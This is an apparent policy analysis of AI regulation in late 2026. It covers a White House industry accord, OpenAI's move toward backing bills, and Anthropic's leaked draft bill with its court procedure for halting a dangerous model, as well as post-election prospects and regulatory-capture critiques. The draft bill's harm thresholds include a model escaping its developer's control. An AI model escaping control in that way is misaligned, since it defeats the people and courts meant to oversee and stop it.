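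The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no comparable force. Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than two weeks earlier to admit such evaluators, so the accord cannot have caused those promises. It could still matter for companies that had promised less. Wang and co-authors found that the last time companies made promises to a president, they disclosed least about the parts that outsiders cannot see, which suggests watching those parts of the accord.

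### Why OpenAI began to support regulation

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but later backed the Illinois bill and, "at the 11th hour", an independent auditing bill in California. Its employees claim some of the credit, while the company attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. Curi quotes a source close to the Trump administration who said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. The source had no reason to flatter the researchers, but if they disliked OpenAI's new position, they might rather blame its staff than admit that the politics had changed.

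One would expect late support from a company that thinks regulation is inevitable. If a bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing, endorsing it concedes little and may earn the company some influence over how the state applies the law. OpenAI had also asked for mandatory national rules in September, according to Reuters in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). National rules would hold back its rivals as well, and one set of rules is cheaper to follow than many.

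Meta is a rough comparison, since it also had an accident and signatories of the July letter. It had put $65 million into politics to support its position on AI, but in October it took back $25 million, which the reporter Teddy Schleifer called an unusual step. The public backlash probably explains much of the timing, since two companies with very different leaders retreated in the same months. Staff pressure may help explain why OpenAI went further and endorsed particular bills. Staff influence would be clearer if OpenAI supported a bill that might fail without its support, or one that could stop its own training runs.

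### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic used to be the lab most clearly opposed to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company's lobbying of Congress in May 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation angered White House officials. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic still told Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

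On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and created a procedure for stopping a dangerous model.

The procedure begins with an outside evaluator, whom the lab may pay. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk must be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that makes those dangers worse.

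The Commerce Secretary must then sign a detailed case explaining how and when the model could cause the harm, and show that no milder measure would work. The Secretary must take the case to a single federal court in Washington. The judge owes no deference to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to Wiblin, an order expires after 45 days, and the government has to prove its case again to renew it.

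Keeping a model switched off for a year would therefore take nine orders in a row. If the government had an independent 90 per cent chance of winning each order, it would win all nine only 39 per cent of the time. A single order would also be shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei now wants labs to wait before using each new frontier model to help build its successor.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, so they might compete to offer labs the least bothersome audit. It also doesn't let the Commerce Department set safety standards, which would leave Congress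 as the only source of stronger rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" and thought the draft would make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

The draft requires a "present or impending" danger, and Wiblin is unsure whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would qualify. He also found a clause that seems meant to stop states from halting models on their own, but a drafting error left it without effect.

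Others viewed the draft more favorably. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It gives evaluators better access to information, and a court could halt a model's training or its use inside the lab as well as its release. On paper, that power covers autonomous development more directly than any law in the table, but the government could hardly ever use it.

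thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, infers that Anthropic fears the government's power over Anthropic more than it worries about the government's inability to restrain everyone. The company had reasons for that fear. The administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Wiblin sympathises, but thinks that the obvious remedy would be to leave power with the states, or at least to let their attorneys general go to the same court.

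Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied on 18 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that he admitted the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. He said the damage threshold came from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider it. He defended a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model could be abused, but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody can use the power. Anthropic was also working on ways to stop labs from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

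thezvi was not satisfied. He argues that when a mistake could be irreversible, the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also reads the draft as an opening bid, and a company does not usually open by asking for less than it wants. Cimino says, however, that the draft left out some measures Anthropic supports, partly because the ideas were too new to put into legal language. The draft is still better evidence of what Anthropic would accept than a public essay is, because the company did not write it to impress the public.

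### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

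On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month. Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI, can veto a bill. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him. Labs therefore have more reason than before to prepare for a federal law, but they cannot count on one soon. States may act first, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

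Anthropic's position changed in the same weeks. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. WPXI reports that he also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, whereas the October draft included no licensing.

This is a real concession to the critics, but it is hard to say who won it. Cimino had promised changes before the election. After the election, a bill overriding strong state laws had little chance in the new House, so Anthropic gave up something it probably could no longer get. Wiblin had urged the company's employees to object, and some may have, but there is no public record of how many did or what they said to Amodei.

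### Do safety warnings shut out competitors?

Some critics think labs exaggerate the danger to get governments to pass rules only large companies can afford. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let labs with large legal teams write the rules and keep everyone else out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected that the October draft could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

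The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. If compliance cost every lab $100 million a year, it would take less than 0.2 per cent of revenue at a lab with $60 billion in revenue, but nearly 17 per cent at one with $600 million.

Exemptions for small firms remove much of this problem. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act likewise covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither rule would impose compliance costs on an ordinary start-up. A challenger would start to face those costs just as it became a threat to the leaders,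 but a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford them.

A national rule might even help some smaller companies. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state laws are particularly expensive for these companies. Schruers has his own interest in the argument, though, because he speaks for technology companies that want fewer state laws.

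The best answer to the charge is that a company's motives do not determine whether its warning is true. Many of the researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed have no stake in a frontier lab, and half of all respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or more. Coxon issued his warning as he resigned. Anthropic has also made choices that helped its competitors. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's claim that the company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. Amodei is an interested party, but the period when customers could not buy the model is on record.

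A mandatory wait before labs use new models to help build their successors would burden the leading labs most, because it would apply to models that advance the frontier. It would also protect those labs from being overtaken by one another, so a lab in front might gladly accept it. A lab's support for such a rule could therefore reflect sincere fear, self-interest or both.

A company that wanted to shut out competitors would have asked for strict licences and a regulator with the power to refuse them, but the October draft contained neither. The draft would have made every frontier lab, including Anthropic, harder to stop. Critics who worry about regulatory capture therefore have better evidence that labs want weak rules for themselves than that they want strict rules for newcomers.
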